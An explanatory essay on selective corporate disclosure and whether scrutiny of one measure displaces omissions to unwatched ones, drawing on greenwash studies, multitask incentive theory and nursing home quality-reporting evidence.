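# Selective disclosure on measures that outsiders do not watch

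## Selective disclosure and how it can move to unwatched measures

Selective disclosure means publishing accurate information that is favourable or harmless while leaving out damaging information. The term comes up most often in writing about companies' environmental reports. A manufacturer might accurately report its water use, paper recycling and electricity consumption but omit the arsenic that its plants discharge into a river. Every statement in the report would be true, but a reader who took it as a fair account of the manufacturer's environmental impact would be badly wrong.

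Whether a company can get away with selective disclosure depends on who is watching. A measure is any quantity or fact about itself that a company could report, such as its methane emissions or workplace injuries. Outsiders follow some measures closely and ignore others. Scrutiny is attention from outsiders who can detect a false or missing report on a measure and punish the company for it, whether through a fine, lost customers or bad publicity.

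A company may well report honestly on the measures outsiders watch while leaving out information on others. A stronger suspicion is that scrutiny makes these omissions worse, because when regulators or campaigners focus on one measure, the company reports it faithfully and moves its omissions to another. Researchers have studied this longest with environmental data. The same suspicion can arise about AI developers, whose scores on public tests draw wide attention while much else about their systems is visible only to them.

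### Omission, lying and vague wording

Selective disclosure on environmental matters is commonly called greenwash, a term people use loosely. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) built what they believed to be the first economic model of the practice. One dictionary they consulted defined greenwash as disinformation, which implies deliberately false messages. They thought this missed activists' usual complaint that companies present true, positive information out of context. They defined greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding some of the bad, so that its image is better than it deserves.

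One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of environmental progress. Campaigners replied in 2003 that the company had installed those systems on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law set the strictest standards in the industry. The systems did what the company said, but the company left out that its other 23 ships didn't have them.

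Vague wording misleads in a different way from selective disclosure. Nobody can check a label such as "kind to the planet" because it commits the seller to nothing definite. A selective report contains definite claims that hold up when checked, which is part of why it persuades. TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm whose 2007 survey Lyon and Maxwell describe, put the two in separate categories when it examined the claims on 1,018 products in large North American stores. It also had categories for fibbing and for claims without proof. By far the most common fault, found in 57 percent of the products, was the hidden trade-off, in which a seller might call a paper green because of its recycled content without mentioning the energy and water used to make it.

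American securities law draws a similar line. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of nearly 3 percent. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping body voted to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020, but the company did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were contracting for less storage, its share price fell 41 percent, and an investor sued. The Court held unanimously that the anti-fraud rule the investor invoked covers false statements and half-truths (statements that are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information). It does not cover pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing and the silence carries no special meaning. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court,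 quotes Justice Sotomayor's illustration: a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents that he "had dessert" has told a half-truth, while not mentioning it at all would be a pure omission.

Selective disclosure is usually a half-truth, because the company does speak and what it says affects how readers judge what it leaves out. It can also be a pure omission. A company that publishes accurate greenhouse gas figures and has never published anything about ammonia may have made no statement that its silence on ammonia makes misleading. An investor suing under a rule that covers only half-truths could then have no case, although the regulator can still enforce its own disclosure requirements. Leaving out a measure entirely can therefore be legally safer than making a misleading remark about it.

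In psychological research on deception, *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. It distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, which is passive, and from lying by commission, which uses false statements. Selective disclosure combines an omission with a set of true figures that may mislead in the same way as paltering. It can also be unplanned, since a company can publish the figures it happens to collect and never think about the others.

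### A score for selective disclosure

In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) built a measure of selective disclosure that can be used to compare thousands of companies. It compares how much a company appears to disclose with how much of its environmental damage the disclosures cover. They built it from data bought from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental costs of companies' operations.

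Marquis and colleagues explain the absolute disclosure ratio in an online appendix. Trucost divides a company's annual revenue among 464 industries. For each industry it identifies the relevant indicators from a list of more than 700, which covers natural resources used and pollutants released to air, land and water. It then counts how many of these the company has published, accepting only quantitative figures for its worldwide operations. A company that says it releases arsenic without stating the amount gets no credit. The ratio is the number of indicators published divided by the number relevant.

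To weigh the indicators, Trucost estimates how much of each pollutant the company releases, by multiplying its revenue in each industry by the average release per dollar of revenue there. It multiplies each amount by an estimate of the harm per unit, for instance $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. The share of the total harm that comes from the published indicators is the weighted disclosure ratio. The score is the difference:

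selective disclosure = (indicators published ÷ relevant indicators) − (damage from published indicators ÷ damage from all relevant indicators)

An earlier working-paper version of the study, by Marquis and Toffel, applies the formula to a hypothetical railroad. The railroad publishes figures for 22 of the 27 pollutants its operations involve, so its absolute ratio is 22 ÷ 27, or 0.81, which makes it look very open. But those 22 pollutants account for only 51 percent of its environmental damage. The five it leaves out, which might be ammonia, nitrous oxide, methane, hydrofluorocarbons and volatile organic compounds, account for the other 49 percent. Its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

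The scale runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the company published its milder indicators and left out worse ones, and a negative score means the reverse. Suppose a company has two relevant indicators: greenhouse gases, which cause $300,000 of damage, and arsenic, which causes $700,000. If it publishes only the greenhouse gases, it has disclosed half of its indicators but 30% of its damage, so it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If it publishes only the arsenic, it scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2.

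A company that publishes everything scores 0 because both ratios equal 1, and a company that publishes nothing also scores 0 because both ratios equal 0. The score measures how misleading the mix of published and unpublished information is, so it does not distinguish full disclosure from none.

The researchers used this score to study 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, when environmental reporting was growing fast. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) describes the prevailing view that poor performers publicise the good and hide the bad, since investors may penalise a company that reveals a poor record. On this view, the most damaging companies would be the most selective. But Marquis, Toffel and Zhou explain in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* that regulators and campaigners watch the worst polluters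 most closely, and that those companies have the most trouble getting away with selective disclosure.

The second pull was stronger. Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective, especially in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to international norms of openness. In the working paper's estimates, which rest on 15,037 company-years, a company one standard deviation worse in environmental damage had a selectivity score about 0.10 lower, nearly half the standard deviation of the scores (0.23). Neither civil liberties nor the number of environmental groups per million people in a company's home country had a detectable link with selectivity in general, but both strengthened the tendency of more damaging companies to be less selective. This interaction is the study's best evidence that scrutiny reduces selectivity, since it appears where campaigners have both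 a target and the freedom to speak.

This evidence is still indirect, because Marquis and Toffel did not count the inspections, news stories or campaigns that each company faced. They inferred scrutiny from how damaging a company was and where it had its headquarters. They also say that they could not observe motives and that some selective disclosure may be inadvertent. The average score was slightly negative, at −0.10, so the typical company in the sample did not lean towards its harmless indicators, and companies like the railroad in the example were a minority.

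Pressure against selective disclosure could also lead some companies to disclose nothing. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not learn the outcome, and outsiders cannot tell whether a missing result is unknown or concealed. An activist audits companies that report only good news and punishes those found to have hidden bad news. In this model, more pressure from the activist deters greenwash and pushes companies with poor expected performance to disclose more. But it also deters some companies with good expected performance from disclosing anything, because publishing good news invites an audit. On the score that Marquis and colleagues use, a company that stopped disclosing would move to 0, as would one that began disclosing fully. Marquis and Toffel allowed for this by rerunning their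 analysis without the companies that published nothing, and the results barely changed.

A harder limit is that the index cannot account for any harm that Trucost does not track, since an untracked harm enters neither ratio. Suppose that the railroad also released, without disclosing it, an untracked twenty-eighth pollutant whose damage equalled a fifth of the damage from all the pollutants on the list. A complete index would give 22 ÷ 28 = 0.79 for the absolute ratio and 0.51 ÷ 1.2 = 0.43 for the weighted one, and a score of about 0.36. The actual index would still give 0.30. It would also miss a company that secretly polluted far more than others in its industry, because Trucost estimates releases from industry averages. These gaps matter if companies shift their omissions to measures that nobody watches, because the list includes only harms that somebody has already thought to track.

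This score also does not fit the suspicion that scrutiny moves omissions to measures outsiders do not watch. Marquis and Toffel mention a steel or cement maker that publishes its greenhouse gas emissions and nothing else. Greenhouse gases cause most of the damage in those industries, so the company gets a low score, meaning that it is hardly selective. Yet reporting the one figure everybody asks for and omitting the rest is the behavior the suspicion describes. The score ranks indicators by how much harm they represent rather than by how closely outsiders watch them, so it matches the suspicion only where the watched measures are the harmless ones.

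### The displacement claim

The displacement claim is that closer outside scrutiny of one measure causes a company to omit more bad news about another, or to behave worse on it, than it would have if scrutiny of the first had stayed the same. The usual reasons for expecting this are that companies put effort into what is rewarded and that busy readers overlook what a report leaves out.

By this definition, displacement can occur even if reporting on B improves over the years, as long as it would have improved more without the new scrutiny of A. Displacement can also be unintentional or partial. Criminologists, who have argued about a similar problem for decades, illustrate partial displacement with simple numbers. If extra policing prevents 100 crimes on one street and causes 50 on the next, the city still has 50 fewer crimes.

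A hypothetical gas producer might start reporting its methane emissions accurately after campaigners with infrared cameras publicise its leaks. Its selective disclosure could then move to how often its wastewater tanks spill, which outsiders take little interest in.

The company may move its inspection crews to the methane valves and leave the tanks unchecked, causing more spills. This can happen even if it publishes every spill.

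A company may instead start leaving out information on measures that outsiders do not watch. For example, its tanks may spill as often as before, but its annual report no longer includes a table of spills. The public then knows less about the river, even though its condition is no worse.

Sometimes only the audience's attention may move. For example, journalists who used to read a company's whole annual report might now turn straight to the methane page. The company has the same spills and still reports them in a table on page 60, but the journalists no longer read it. This is not displacement, because the company has changed nothing. It does make the table easier to omit later, because fewer people would notice.

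Changes in conduct, reporting and outside attention each require different data. Only a physical count of spills can establish a change in conduct. Old reports are enough to establish that a table has disappeared. What outsiders wrote and asked about can show a shift in their attention. The easiest mistake is to confuse conduct with reporting, because reported spills can fall when tanks become safer or when the company reports fewer of its spills.

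Scrutiny of one measure can also improve reporting or conduct on others, which is called spillover. The gas producer might buy a monitoring system to satisfy its critics on methane, find that the system logs spills too, and publish both. Marquis and Toffel predicted a similar "spillover effect" in companies that list their shares on a foreign stock exchange. These listings bring stricter rules on financial reporting, which they expected would get managers used to openness and lead them to apply it to matters the rules do not cover. Companies with a foreign listing did have lower selective disclosure scores on the environment, averaging −0.106 against −0.051 for the others. This is only weak evidence of spillover, because companies choose whether to list abroad, and those that do may have been more open to begin with.

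A standing gap is an unwatched measure that goes unreported for reasons unrelated to scrutiny elsewhere. The gas producer may never have published its spills, because no law requires it and nobody asked. When campaigners turn to methane, they make the gap more noticeable but do not cause it, though observers may think they did. A standing gap may be as harmful as displacement, but campaigners and regulators should infer from it that the extra scrutiny of methane has not reduced disclosure of spills.

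Manipulation of the watched measure is a different problem, because A itself becomes misleading. The producer might tighten its valves on days when it expects the cameras, or report methane only from its newest wells. Some real cases are hard to classify. Lyon and Maxwell describe a voluntary U.S. Department of Energy programme that let electric utilities report cuts in greenhouse gases either for single projects or for the whole company. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the programme reduced theirs. One could call this manipulation if emissions count as one measure, or selective disclosure if project savings and company totals count as two. Researchers have to decide how finely to divide the measures before they look at the data.

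### How to tell displacement from a standing gap

When police concentrate on one place, critics commonly object that crime will simply move elsewhere, and criminologists have checked whether it does. A U.S. Justice Department guide by Guerette (2009), *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, explains that offenders could change the time, place, target, method or type of crime. It also describes the opposite effect, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime falls in places or at times that the police did not target. Guerette and a co-author, Bowers, reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects, containing 572 checks for such effects. Evaluators had found displacement in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent. These percentages do not carry over to companies, but they show that displacement can seem inevitable and still be absent in most of the cases where people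 look for it, and that its opposite can be equally common.

For companies, the minimum evidence is a record of reporting on both A and B from before and after scrutiny of A rose, and the same records for a comparison group of similar companies on which scrutiny did not rise. A single report is never enough. For example, three more invented gas producers each omitted their methane figure until campaigners arrived and now publish it accurately. Each has ten other relevant indicators that outsiders ignore and now publishes four of them, so their latest reports are identical.

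| Case | Other indicators published before | Other indicators published after | Comparison companies, before and after | Effect of the scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7, then 7 | −3 |
| Standing gap | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4, then 4 | 0 |
| Spillover | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1, then 1 | +3 |

The last column is the change in the company under scrutiny minus the change in the comparison companies. For the producer in the top row, this is (4 − 7) − (7 − 7) = −3. If the three companies cause the same damage, the index that Marquis and colleagues devised would give them the same score for the latest year, because it counts only what a company publishes that year. A critic who compared the three latest reports would accuse all three producers of the same thing, but the accusation would be true of only one.

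The comparison companies matter as much as the earlier reports. Suppose they had also gone from seven indicators to four, perhaps because an industry body had withdrawn its reporting template. The effect would then be (4 − 7) − (4 − 7) = 0, and the drop in the top row would have nothing to do with the methane campaign. If instead the comparison companies had gone from four to seven while the producer in the middle row stayed at four, the effect would be (4 − 4) − (7 − 4) = −3. Without the campaign, the producer would have disclosed more, as the others did, so what looked like a long-standing gap would be displacement.

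A plain count of indicators is crude because it treats leaving out the figure for office paper the same as leaving out the figure for benzene. A serious test would weight each indicator by the damage it represents, as the weighted disclosure ratio does. It would also need some independent information on conduct, since a missing spill table means little if the company had no spills.

*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity* presents a statistic that relates changes in crime in a buffer zone around the targeted area to changes in the target itself. It relies on the principle that researchers can attribute displacement to a prevention effort only if crime fell in the target. The equivalent for companies is to check first whether the campaign changed anything about methane. If neither the producer's methane emissions nor its methane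 reporting changed, the campaign is a poor explanation for the missing spill table. This rule is slightly too strict for companies, though. A producer that already reported its methane honestly might respond to new scrutiny by guarding that record more carefully and neglecting its tanks. Its published methane figures would then hardly change while its conduct on spills got worse.

The other rule is to decide in advance where to look. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises police analysts to begin with a logical reason to expect displacement to a particular place, target or type of crime. A company could report dozens of measures, and in any year a few of them will get worse by chance, so a researcher who searches through all of them after a campaign will find something that looks like displacement. Naming B in advance, with a reason (the same crews inspect the valves and the tanks,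 or the same office compiles both tables), makes the test much harder to pass by luck.

The study by Marquis and colleagues does not meet this standard, and they did not design it to. They follow companies over four years, but they compare more damaging companies with less damaging ones and some countries with others. Their study has no case in which scrutiny of one indicator rises while scrutiny of another stays the same. They find that closely watched companies are less selective overall, which counts somewhat against the idea that scrutiny only moves omissions from one measure to another. This finding leaves open what happens when outsiders watch only a few measures.

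Another difficulty is that scrutiny seldom falls on companies at random. Marquis and Toffel cite research showing that activists often pick the most visible companies and those already struggling with the issue in question. A methane campaign may therefore target a producer whose spill reporting was already deteriorating, and anyone comparing that producer with well-run rivals would wrongly attribute the decline to the campaign. Several years of earlier records would help show that the decline began before the campaign.

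Such records are often lacking, because outsiders by assumption do not watch B and so have had little reason to collect figures on it. If a company once published B and then stopped, its old reports preserve the evidence. If it never published B and nobody else measured it, its reporting on B cannot have got worse, but its conduct may have, and comparing published reports will not reveal that.

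## The multitask argument: effort follows what is rewarded

The economics of pay gives one reason to expect displacement. An employer may be able to measure only some of the things it wants from a worker. If it pays extra for those, the worker has a reason to do more of them and less of everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

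They opened with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the tests and give up on curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression, and they thought a fixed wage would do less damage. Factories have the same problem. A manager can easily count a worker's output but may struggle to judge its quality, so payment by the piece can produce more pieces of worse quality. If the manager then starts checking quality, workers may keep up their speed by abusing the shared machines, whose care is a third task.

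*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a later field experiment by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, found this trade-off among 126 workers in Chinese factories. Workers offered a bonus for quantity produced more at the expense of quality.

### How the model works

The model has a principal, who benefits from the work, and an agent, who does it. The agent decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Effort is a burden to the agent, and each additional unit is more burdensome than the one before. The principal cannot see effort and has only signals of it, such as test scores, which contain random error. The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. If a task gives no signal, the principal cannot tie pay to it.

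Most people dislike an uncertain income, so an agent whose pay depends on a noisy signal wants compensation for the risk. This makes badly measured work expensive for the principal to reward. Earlier models with a single task already included this effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that the best reward for one task also depends on the agent's other tasks and how well the principal can measure them.

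An agent keeps adding effort to a task until the reward for a little more only just matches the added burden. Effort on one task can also change the burden of working on another. If it makes further work on the other task harder, perhaps because the same person does both and gets tired, the two tasks are substitutes. If it makes that work easier, they are complements.

A small example shows how much depends on this. Take again the hypothetical gas producer with leaking valves and wastewater tanks that spill. Let e₁ be its effort on methane and e₂ its effort on spills, and let s₁ and s₂ be what it gains from each unit. The gain might be money, reputation or the satisfaction of doing the job properly. Suppose that its costs are

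cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

where γ (gamma) is a number between −1 and 1. A positive γ makes the tasks substitutes, and a negative γ makes them complements. The producer chooses its efforts to make s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ minus this cost as large as possible. At the best choice, the gain from one more unit of each kind of effort equals its cost:

s₁ = e₁ + γe₂

s₂ = e₂ + γe₁

Solving the two equations gives

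e₁ = (s₁ − γs₂)/(1 − γ²)

e₂ = (s₂ − γs₁)/(1 − γ²)

Both rewards start at 1. Then a campaign raises the reward for work on methane to 1.5 and leaves the reward for work on spills at 1.

| γ | Effort on methane, before and after | Effort on spills, before and after | Effect on spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67, then 1.33 | 0.67, then 0.33 | Displacement |
| 0 | 1, then 1.5 | 1, then 1 | None |
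| −0.5 | 2, then 2.67 | 2, then 2.33 | Spillover |

Effort on methane rises in every row, so anyone who looked only at methane would think the campaign had worked each time. Effort on spills halves when γ is 0.5. The extra 0.67 units of methane work raise the cost of the next unit of spill work by 0.33. The reward for spill work has not changed, so the producer does less of it until that cost is 1 again. When γ is −0.5, the extra methane work lowers the cost of spill work, and the producer does more of both. The sign of γ determines whether the campaign causes displacement or spillover.

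Suppose that the producer gains nothing from work on spills, so s₂ = 0. If γ is zero or positive, it makes no effort on spills before or after the campaign. (With a positive γ the formula gives a negative number, but effort cannot fall below zero.) This is a standing gap, because the campaign can displace effort only from an unwatched task that the company was already doing for some reason. If γ is −0.5, effort on spills rises from 0.67 to 1 as a by-product of the work on methane, even though nobody rewards it.

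### Why a flat wage can be best

The principal in the model wants to know what to pay. Suppose the principal gains b₁ from each unit of work on the measured task and b₂ from each unit on a task that it cannot measure, and that the agent has some motive of its own to do both. With the cost function above, the formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive for the best bonus on the measured task becomes

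bonus = (b₁ − γb₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − γ²))

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of random error in the signal. Higher values of either reduce the bonus, as in the older models. The new term is γb₂, the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus drives out.

If γ is 0.5 and the unmeasured work is worth twice as much as the measured work, then b₁ − γb₂ = 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the principal should offer no bonus even if it can measure the rewarded task perfectly. The table shows the same result. The larger reward raises methane work by 0.67 units and lowers spill work by 0.33 units, and the gain and loss are equal in value. If spill work were worth three times as much, the best bonus would be negative, because the principal would want to discourage the measured work. With γ at −0.5 and spill work worth twice as much, the best bonus doubles to 2, because it also encourages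 work that the principal cannot reward directly.

The result is stronger when all effort comes out of a single pool of time. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract then has a fixed price and no incentives, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

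The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and, within that amount, do not much mind how they divide their time. A builder on a fixed price will therefore divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends all the time on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctual completion, although delays are common and upsetting. Commercial construction contracts often do because, they argue, the work is more standardised, which lets buyers specify and check its quality.

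A principal can also change how tasks are divided between workers. In another version of the model, two identical workers share many small tasks. The best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with stronger incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. A school could have some teachers drill basic skills for a bonus while others teach reasoning for a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that this exaggerates how freely a principal can divide work, since a principal can't make one person responsible for the speed of a job and another for its quality.

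### From effort to disclosure

In corporate reporting, outsiders such as regulators, customers and investors play the employer's role in the model, and the company plays the worker's. Measuring and publishing take scarce staff time, so work on one measure competes with work on another. Outsiders reward only the measures they watch. If these assumptions hold, closer scrutiny of methane will leave the company with less time for its figures on spills.

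The comparison is imperfect even if these premises hold. In the model, a single principal sets every reward and considers the effort a bonus draws away from other tasks, but a company faces many outsiders who do not coordinate. Campaigners against methane have no particular reason to ease off to protect a river, and may not know that it is at risk. So no one is obviously in a position to follow the advice to keep incentives weak, except perhaps a regulator responsible for both methane and the river.

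The claim that disclosure takes scarce staff time is reasonable for figures that a company does not yet have. To learn how much its tanks spill, the gas producer must send people to look, record each spill, estimate volumes and check the records. Under pressure over methane, it may never do this work. But leaving out a figure that it already has saves almost no effort. Once the count of spills is in a spreadsheet, adding it to the annual report takes minutes. The multitask argument can therefore explain why a company lacks a figure, but it is a poor explanation for withholding one it has.

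A disclosure model fits a hidden figure better than a multitask model does. In *Nothing but the Truth?*, de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson (2020) describe companies that may privately receive information about their conduct, such as a measurement of their greenhouse gas emissions, and can choose whether to disclose it. Markets then form beliefs based on what a company publishes and whether it publishes anything. The manager's decision depends on how outsiders will react to a bad number or a missing one, and hiring more staff would not change that.

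Shifting effort between tasks can still lead to an omission indirectly. If the producer moves its inspection crews to the methane valves, the neglected tanks may spill more often, and a manager may drop the table of spills to avoid embarrassment. Dropping the table takes no effort, but the manager has a reason to do it because the two tasks compete for the crews' time. This explanation is testable because spills would have to increase before the table disappeared. If independent records showed that the tanks were as safe as ever, the omission would need another explanation.

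The claim that outsiders reward only watched measures is seldom strictly true. Laws require some attention to spills, neighbouring landowners complain about them, and many engineers would be ashamed of a leaking tank. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers do some teaching of higher-order thinking without being paid for it. Scrutiny can also spread, since a reporter who visits a gas field to ask about methane may notice the tanks. In the example with γ at 0.5, effort on spills stays at 0.67, with no displacement, if the reward for work on spills rises by half as much as the reward for work on methane (0.25 against 0.5).

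The model with a single pool of effort assumes that tasks compete for that effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom list this among its limitations because it excludes complementary tasks. For a company, competition is most plausible over a few months, while the number of staff is fixed. Over several years the company can hire, and if it can hire enough people at the same wage, more work on methane need not make work on spills more expensive.

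Reporting in particular has large shared costs. A monitoring system bought for methane may also log spills, which the company can then report at little extra cost. That makes γ negative, so the model predicts spillover. *Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* reports a similar pattern in medicine, under a scheme that paid for better results on certain patient outcomes in a single-payer health system. Outcomes outside the scheme also improved when doctors treated them in much the same way as the rewarded ones. When the treatment was different, the scheme had no detectable effect on them, positive or negative.

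Conduct and reporting can therefore move in opposite directions within one company. If the same crews look after valves and tanks, a methane campaign may cause more spills. If the same database records leaks and spills, the campaign may also lead the company to report its spills more completely. The published spill figures would then rise suddenly for both reasons.

### Visible and invisible good works

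Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent responds to rewards that a principal has set. A company that spends money on good causes often has a different problem, because it is trying to influence what customers think of it. Wu, Zhang and Xie (2020), in *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing*, modelled this as a game in which companies sell to customers who care about social responsibility but can observe only some of what companies do. Some companies want only profit, while others also care about the social good. Customers cannot tell directly which kind of company they are buying from, so they judge by the spending they can see.

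In Wu and colleagues' model, greenwashing means that a profit-driven company spends on visible causes to pass for a responsible one. When transparency is low, the profit-driven company greenwashes, which prevents customers from making informed choices but raises total spending on social responsibility. When transparency is high enough, greenwashing stops, and a responsible company may spend extra on visible causes to keep imitators away. This extra spending shrinks as transparency rises further.

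In a simplified example with invented numbers, a responsible company spends 10 on each of ten initiatives. Customers pay a premium worth 50 to any company whose visible spending matches a responsible company's. The responsible company would spend up to 15 extra on visible initiatives to avoid being confused with an imitator.

| Initiatives customers can see | Cost of imitation without extra spending | Responsible company spends | Profit-driven company spends | Total |
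|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| 4 | 40 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With three initiatives visible, imitation costs 30 and earns 50, so it is profitable. The responsible company could stop it only by spending 20 more, which is above its limit, so it tolerates the imitator. With four visible, the responsible company can remove the profit by spending an extra 10, which raises the cost of imitation to 50. With five visible, imitation already costs 50, so the responsible company does not need to spend anything extra. Customers can judge companies best in the bottom row, but the companies' total spending is also lowest there.

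Displacement is hard to find in these numbers. The profit-driven company spends nothing on invisible initiatives in any row, so its neglect of them is constant. If customers could see only two initiatives and then began to see a third, the company would raise its spending from 20 to 30 without cutting anything.

A limited budget could bring back competition between causes, because money for a newly visible cause would have to come from another one. Wu and colleagues studied budget limits and found that a larger budget can lead to a worse social outcome, as can greater bargaining power for consumers.

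*Greenwashing Under Competition*, a more recent paper, adds advertising and rivalry between companies. In its model, a profit-driven company can imitate a responsible one through visible good works or by advertising them. When transparency is low, greenwashing persists if competition is weak. If competition is intense, the responsible company spends more than it otherwise would to prevent greenwashing. Both models concern what companies spend rather than which figures they publish, but they show that extra attention to one measure can increase a company's total effort instead of redistributing it.

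### Nursing homes

The closest thing to a direct test of the multitask argument comes from American nursing homes. In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, began publishing comparable scores for every nursing home in six pilot states, and in November it extended the scheme to the whole country. The scores covered a few measures, such as the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities. State inspectors continued to check each home every year on about 190 points, most of which the scores did not cover.

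Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after nursing homes' scores began to be published, they improved on the reported measures and worsened on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into care, and consumer demand became sensitive to the published scores. Lu took this as a sign that homes had moved effort from one kind of quality to another without necessarily raising quality overall.

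A companion paper on ownership, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, gives the clearest details. Lu used inspections of 5,434 homes between January and September 2002. The scheme reached the pilot states first, so Lu could compare the change in those states with the change in the others over the same months. In the pilot states, the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems, a published measure, fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6. The share of residents confined to bed also fell. Three other published measures did not improve significantly, including the one on daily activities. Lu suggests that some measures are too hard to improve, since even the best nursing may not enable a person who cannot walk to dress and wash alone.

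Inspectors in the pilot states also issued about 1.2 more citations for substandard care per visit than they would have without the scheme. The increase was concentrated in residents' quality of life and the running of the home, areas far from the published measures. Citations hardly changed in the unpublished parts of medical and nursing care. Lu tentatively suggests that this care benefited from the same improvements in practice as the published measures but also lost some of the nurses' time, and that the two effects cancelled out. In the example's terms, γ was close to zero for neighbouring tasks and positive for remote ones. Nonprofit homes reacted like commercial ones, so the pattern does not depend on owners who want only profit.

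This is good evidence for the displacement claim because it includes records from before and after, a comparison group, and inspectors' information about the measures that few people watched. Citations in the two groups of states followed parallel trends before April 2002. Lu also looked for signs that homes had improved their scores by admitting healthier residents, and found none.

The evidence is still limited because only six states had the scheme early, and the data cover only a few months after it began, when homes had little time to hire. Inspectors may also see homes at their best. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes react strongly to a major inspection and that nearly all of these reactions stop as soon as it is over. The published scores also rest largely on information from the homes themselves, and research summarised in *Underreporting of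 Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* found substantial underreporting nationally on at least some indicators. If homes also underreported in 2002, part of the improvement on the watched measures may have been false.

Lu does not conclude that the scheme did harm. The published measures may be the ones that matter most to residents' health, and moving effort towards them would then be sensible. The number of citations cannot settle this, because a citation over paperwork counts the same as one over a resident's dignity.

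Other researchers found the reverse. They followed short-stay patients, most of them recovering after a hospital stay, in 13,683 homes from 1999 to 2005. Once the scores were published, unreported care improved overall along with reported care. Unreported care improved most in homes that already scored well or that improved a lot on the published measures, and it stayed the same or got worse in homes with low scores. Good managers may improve both kinds of care whether or not anyone publishes scores, so the link between the two may partly reflect who runs the home.

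*Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* covers the same years with a firmer comparison, since its control group is small nursing homes that did not have to publish scores. Two of the three published measures improved. The rate of potentially preventable returns to hospital did not improve significantly, and in some cases rose. Nobody published that rate, although it is arguably a better guide to how well a home cares for its patients.

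These findings are compatible if γ differs between homes. A well-run home can use the same training and records for many kinds of care, whereas a struggling one has to take nurses off one job to do another. The studies also cover different periods, the first few months in Lu and several years in the others. If these differences explain the results, displacement is most likely in organisations that are short of staff and in the first months after scrutiny rises.

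Unrewarded work can also suffer when the incentives of the people doing it have not changed. Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, studied a regional reform that changed how hospitals in the English National Health Service were paid. Mortality rose by about 0.32 percentage points, relative to other regions, among untargeted emergency patients whose physicians had no exposure to the incentives. A shift in those physicians' own effort is therefore an unlikely cause, but the hospitals may have moved other resources towards the targeted patients. A company's spill team could similarly lose funding to its methane team, even if the spill team's duties stay the same.

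All of this evidence concerns the quality of care. The government chose which scores to publish, and the homes could not remove a bad one from the website. A company writing an environmental report can usually choose which figures to publish, and including or omitting one it has already collected takes almost no effort. The nursing home evidence therefore supports the multitask argument as an account of conduct, but it cannot show whether scrutiny makes a company withhold what it knows.

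## The attention argument: why an omission goes unnoticed

The multitask argument does not explain why a company would hide a figure it already has. A more likely reason is that the figure looks bad. But hiding it helps only if readers then think better of the company than if they had seen it, and in theory careful readers would not.

### Why hiding should not work

Economists call the result unravelling. Two early versions appear in Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom described a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the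 salesman does best by revealing everything.

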